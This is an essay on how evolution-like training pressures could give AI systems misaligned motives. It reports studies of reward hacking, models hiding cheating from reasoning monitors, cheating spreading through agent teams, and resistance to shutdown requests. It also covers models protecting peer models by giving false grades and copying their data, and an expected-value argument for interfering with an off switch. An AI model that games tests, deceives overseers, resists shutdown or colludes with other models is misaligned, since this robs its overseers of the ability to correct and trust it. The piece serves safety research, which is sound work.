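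Cotra herself gave the evolution anchor only a 10% weight and based most of her forecast on other comparisons, including one with a human lifetime. Her central date for human-level AI was in the 2050s, which no longer seems plausible according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Companies have built their current models with a tiny fraction of 10^41 operations. But those models learned from text by people whose brains evolution had already produced, so the computation used to train them doesn't show how little a learner would need to become intelligent in a world without that text.

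## What motives these pressures would leave in an AI

If a company reran evolution, or copied parts of it, the resulting system would have motives as well as the ability to learn. The motives of evolved creatures differ from what selection favoured. Two kinds of training could produce equally capable AIs with very different motives, so the choice between them matters for alignment, the effort to make an AI's goals match what people intend.

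### Hot meals and birth control

Natural selection favoured human ancestors who left more descendants, but it mostly worked through desires for other things. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, a companion page to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists a hot meal, a sharper axe, a popular friend and an attractive mate. People who pursued these left more descendants than people who sat looking at the water all day. Humans evolved a separate desire for hot meals, although in principle they could have evolved a single desire for descendants and worked out that they had to eat.

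These desires led to more children as long as food was scarce and sex often led to pregnancy. Then people invented birth control and could have sex without having children. Many people also want children, but very few try to have as many as they can.

Singh and colleagues' hungry-thirsty creature ate most when its reward also penalised thirst, so a mismatch like this can be useful. But a designer who helps a weak learner this way also gives it a dislike of thirst, which remains when the learner no longer needs the help.

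*If Anyone Builds It* argues that AI training will leave mismatched motives for much the same reason. Curing ageing, for example, would probably take an AI that plans, runs its own experiments and keeps going when something fails. Training on hard problems strengthens whatever makes a system persistent, and a desire can make it persistent without exactly matching the company's target. The mismatch may not matter until the system is clever enough to find a new way to satisfy the desire.

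Suppose a coding model receives a reward whenever its program passes a set of tests. It could be aiming for working software, for passed tests or for a pleased user. If the tests are good, all three aims lead to the same program and the same reward, so the reward does not favour any of them. They lead to different behaviour only when something goes wrong, such as when a test is written with the wrong answer.

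The human case is only one example, though. Unlike evolution, people training an AI can choose a reward, check what motives it produces and try again.

### Breeding dogs and breeding machines

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that this control may not last. According to Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine*, he starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, unequal reproduction and inheritance. AI systems in a competitive market meet all three, because companies build many versions and base new ones on those that succeed.

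Selection usually favours creatures that look after themselves. Altruism evolves in special circumstances, such as among relatives or between animals that return favours, and Hendrycks doubts that these circumstances would exist between people and much more capable AIs. He also thinks selection would favour breaking rules. An agent that breaks the law when nobody will notice has more options than one that never does, so companies that use such agents may drive more scrupulous companies out of business.

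Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but the conditions don't specify who does the selecting. Dogs meet them too, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by not breeding aggressive ones. The covariance in Price's equation can be positive for obedience as easily as for aggression. People currently decide which AI systems to build, copy and withdraw, so Boudry and Friederich consider these systems domesticated. Engineers also make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from rival products, which makes the process even less like blind evolution.

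They acknowledge that domesticated doesn't mean safe. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for killing. They also agree with Hendrycks about AIs that "go feral", copying themselves without human control and competing for computing power. Selection could then favour selfishness, as it does in the wild, unless the AIs were clever enough to direct their own evolution.

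Part of the disagreement is about the word "selfish". Hendrycks calls a system selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own design at others' expense, whatever it intends. Boudry and Friederich use the word for an agent that has its own survival as one of its unconditional goals. A chatbot that flatters people into using it could be selfish in Hendrycks's sense even if survival is not one of its goals.

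An AI that understood how people select AIs could also pretend to be tame. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would already have to be selfish to do this, so the pretence can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good answer to Hendrycks, whose argument needs selection to produce the motive. But the reply doesn't help if ordinary task rewards have already taught the AI to hide what it does.

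### Penalties for getting caught

Boudry and Friederich quote a remark by Darwin that points to a weakness in their comparison: "Man can act only on external and visible characters." A breeder can see whether a dog bites, and a company can see what a model writes and does, but the company has no reliable way to see what the model is aiming for.

Byrnes notes in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that penalising an AI for lying is in practice the same as penalising it for getting caught lying, because the penalty can apply only to lies that somebody catches. The first seems sensible, while the second seems like a bad idea.

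Suppose a lie gains a model 1 point, a caught lie costs it 10, and people catch a fraction q of its lies. On average, a lie is worth

1 − 10q

which is −1 if people catch a fifth of the lies. The model can improve its score by becoming more honest. It can also improve it by lying more skilfully, and if people then catch only one lie in 20, each lie is worth 0.5 points. The reward doesn't favour honesty over skilful lying, so the outcome depends on which of the two training happens to find.

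Something like this has happened in experiments. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes earlier work in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning and caught it cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and trained heavily on it, the model kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid its intention. Designers may therefore learn more from an inspection if they keep its results out of the reward.

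Designers can also inspect the training itself, which evolution couldn't do. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* reports that Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning in 2026 because of what its models were learning from the training data. This supports the objection that designers have more control than evolution had, though the data had already affected the models by then.

### What task rewards have taught

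*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) explains why training on tasks can produce cheating. Companies want helpful conversation and working code, but they train on user ratings and passed tests as stand-ins for these goals. Reward hacking means getting a high score on the stand-in by a method the designers didn't intend.

One benchmark in the Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched by the security company Gray Swan (2026), measures how often AI agents exploit a flaw in a task's goal or grading instead of doing the task. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the results across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of cheating, at 0.8%, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 4.1%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

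Reinforcement learning on tasks is standard across the industry, so task rewards alone can't explain why cheating rates range from under 1% to over 60%. Developers evidently have a lot of influence over how much their models cheat, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. Some of the low scores could also come from models that recognise they are being tested.

Even a low rate of cheating may be too high. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent met 100 opportunities as tempting as those in the test and had a 0.8% chance of cheating on each, it would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

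Training a model to cheat in minor ways can also lead it to cheat in more harmful ones. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm. Its rate of successful cheating on tasks where it would do serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. Training only on tasks with no oversight also raised its rate of successful cheating on tasks where it had to evade oversight, from 23% to 50%. All the tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so the cheating didn't have to generalize very far.

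An AI model can recognise a rule and still break it. The British government's AI Security Institute used an automated monitor, which may have missed some cases, to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. It had not told any model to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases outside tests in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and used some deception.

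A model may have learned only the steps that used to earn reward, and none of this shows that it wants a high score in the way a person wants money. The difference matters when those steps stop working, because a model that wanted a high score would look for other ways to get one instead of repeating the steps out of habit.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid's own experiments used faulty tests to distinguish agents that aim to write working software from agents that aim to pass tests. Each programming problem had one visible test that expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task properly. The 17 experiments included 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

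When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When that sentence was added to the instructions for lone agents, 30 of 68 cheated, and when it was removed from the team instructions, 4 of 68 team members with an empty record did.

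Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced cheating but didn't stop it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record still cheated. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

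Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission to cheat, much as people break rules more readily after seeing others do so. The cheat also shows agents a method that works, which would explain why many copied even a rejected cheat. Models learn from human writing, so they could pick up human conformity without any social drive in their reward.

The effect was mostly temporary. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh copy took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. A lasting change would require a company to train on the records, and Vaid does not settle what effect that training would have.

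Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That is good evidence that a capable model doesn't have to follow the group, but it comes from only one model and one kind of task. In another study that Vaid cites, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Surviving for its own sake

An AI might resist being switched off because it values its own survival, or because it couldn't finish a task while off. Training an agent to stay alive, with something like hunger or a risk of permanent death, would tend to produce the first motive, especially in a learner too limited to work out why survival matters. Training on tasks can produce the second motive without any such pressure. The second motive fits Gwern's condition that self-preservation should emerge when continuing to operate brings later rewards.

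The second motive takes only a little arithmetic. Say an agent's operators will press its off switch with probability g, and the agent can reduce this to f by interfering. If it expects a result worth U when it keeps running and P when it shuts down, interfering gains it

(g − f)(U − P)

which is positive whenever U is greater than P. With U = 10, P = 2, g = 0.5 and f = 0.1, the gain is 3.2. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general version of this under six assumptions. One of them is that the agent doesn't mind having tampered with the switch and cares only about what follows.

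Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that this tells us much about real systems. An AI may have many goals, and respect for people's wishes could outweigh the benefit of staying on. He compares the case with his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, unless he asks it to drop it. Dogs evolved a survival drive, so the example suggests that even a creature with such a drive can learn to obey.

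The two motives should lead to different behavior when someone cancels the task or gives it to a better system. An agent that wanted to survive only to finish its work would then have no reason to resist being shut down.

Experiments on models from 2025 gave mixed results. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research had 13 models solve a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three models avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling them to allow shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for OpenAI's o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* reports that models resisted more often when told they would never run again, which suggests a concern with survival itself.

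A DeepMind team found the opposite, according to Thorstad. Three leading models stopped resisting when the team explained that it would wipe them and replace them with a more capable system, as one would expect if the models only wanted the work done. Resistance also disappeared when the team explained how to carry out the shutdown, so confusion about the instructions may have caused some of it.

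Newer models resist less often. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted requests to stop into 150 records of agents at work. These covered 50 programming tasks from each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, and 50 real sessions with developers. Seven models faced six kinds of request at ten points in each record, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the developer sessions.

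The agents mostly gave reasons about the work or about whether to trust the request. On Terminal-Bench, 22% of the non-compliant responses put the task first and 39% called the request suspicious. On SWE-bench, about half gave no reason, and refusals became more common later in the record, when more agents said they had nearly finished. A message that the task had been cancelled produced the least resistance in all three settings. That is more consistent with an interest in finishing the task than with a wish to survive, but unlike most of the others, this message also didn't order the agent to shut down.

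Biyani and colleagues also tested the requests when agents had no way to check them, and planted fake requests in files that the agents read during their work. Stopping for a fake request counts as a failure. The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Didn't comply, signature check available | Didn't comply, no check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
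| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of unsigned requests but complied every time it could check them, so much of what looks like resistance may be caution about impostors. Caution can't explain all of it, because some models confirmed a signature and carried on anyway. When models couldn't check requests, they resisted most after a warning that they had almost used up their token budget. Kimi K3 responded to one such warning by planning to hurry and finish the fix first. Here the budget, a rough counterpart of hunger, strengthened the model's drive to finish the job.

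*The Law of Stop* (2026) warns that studies of shutdown use artificial dilemmas, that models often suspect a test, and that nobody knows how often resistance happens in ordinary use. The developer sessions partly address this, because outside judges found them harder to recognise as tests than the benchmark tasks.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, would require them to accept shutdown. According to THE Journal, it also ranks human control above finishing a task. Some of the non-compliant agents reversed that ranking. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence of how well it works. A designer who gave an AI a need to survive and then trained it to follow such a code would be suppressing a motive they had added.

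### Rivals, allies and care

Training against rivals rewards an agent for whatever makes its opponents lose. In poker, that includes bluffing, and in a world with many players it could include forming alliances and betraying them. These habits might not stay within the game. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on simple poker, it got better at mathematics, so some habits do carry over, and it isn't obvious why only the welcome ones would.

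Redwood Research suggests that training agents to work in teams may teach them to go along with their peers even when those peers misbehave. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes false proofs spreading through the agents' shared library.

Models may even protect one another. tportal's *AI agenti nisu neutralni* reports a 2026 study from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which researchers gave seven models simple jobs, such as deleting files or grading another model's work, that would lead to the other model's shutdown if done properly. All seven often protected the other model without being asked. Some gave false grades, changed settings or copied the other model's data to another server. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused openly, saying the shutdown would be unethical or harmful.

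The models protected other models even when they had no history with them, and did so more often after friendly dealings. This resembles the loyalty that evolution might produce among allies, but these models were not competing for survival. They may have learned it from human writing, which is full of people who refuse to betray a friend. The study doesn't show whether they cared about the other model or were imitating a familiar story.

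Byrnes hopes that social drives could do more good than harm. He notes that the reward function in human brains leads, at least sometimes, to compassion and respect for norms. He thinks understanding how it does this could help people design an AI that cares about human welfare for its own sake, but so far he has only hypotheses about the mechanism. He expects that a powerful reinforcement-learning agent with the wrong reward would not care whether people live or die.

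Even if someone could copy human social drives into an AI, that would not be enough, because people also feel envy, want status and favour their own group. An AI with all these drives might count other AIs as its group, so a designer would have to separate compassion from the other drives and direct it at people. Nobody has yet shown how to do either.

### Whether to publish what works

If some environments lead readily to general intelligence, describing them could help people build it before they know how to control its motives. A reader raised this concern in a comment on Ngo's 2020 post on easy and hard paths, and urged anyone with a useful insight into such environments not to share it. The reader thought sharing it would speed up work on capable AI much more than work on alignment.

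Ngo thought this was sensible but wanted a high bar for staying silent. He argued that safety research depends more on good ideas than capabilities research does, because progress in capabilities owes a lot to computing power. He added that most of the AI researchers who followed such discussions worked on safety, and that too few of them were studying the risks of particular routes to general intelligence. He also thought secrecy would be uncooperative and make a bad impression. He would keep quiet about a trick that made random environments much easier to generate. But he was willing to discuss the importance of training many agents together, even though he considered it a central example of what the reader meant.

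Keeping quiet about these training objectives would achieve less now than in 2020, because the methods behind hide-and-seek, POET and XLand are public and start-ups sell training environments to AI companies. Ngo's point about particular routes has become more important, because the evidence on cheating and shutdown suggests that safety researchers need to know what a model's training rewarded.

Nobody has measured how much harder it is to find an environment that produces an aligned general intelligence than one that produces any general intelligence. Researchers could start by training similar agents in different environments and publishing how each group behaves when it can cheat, deceive a rival or avoid shutdown. A competitor would learn much less about building a capable system from these results than from the training recipe.
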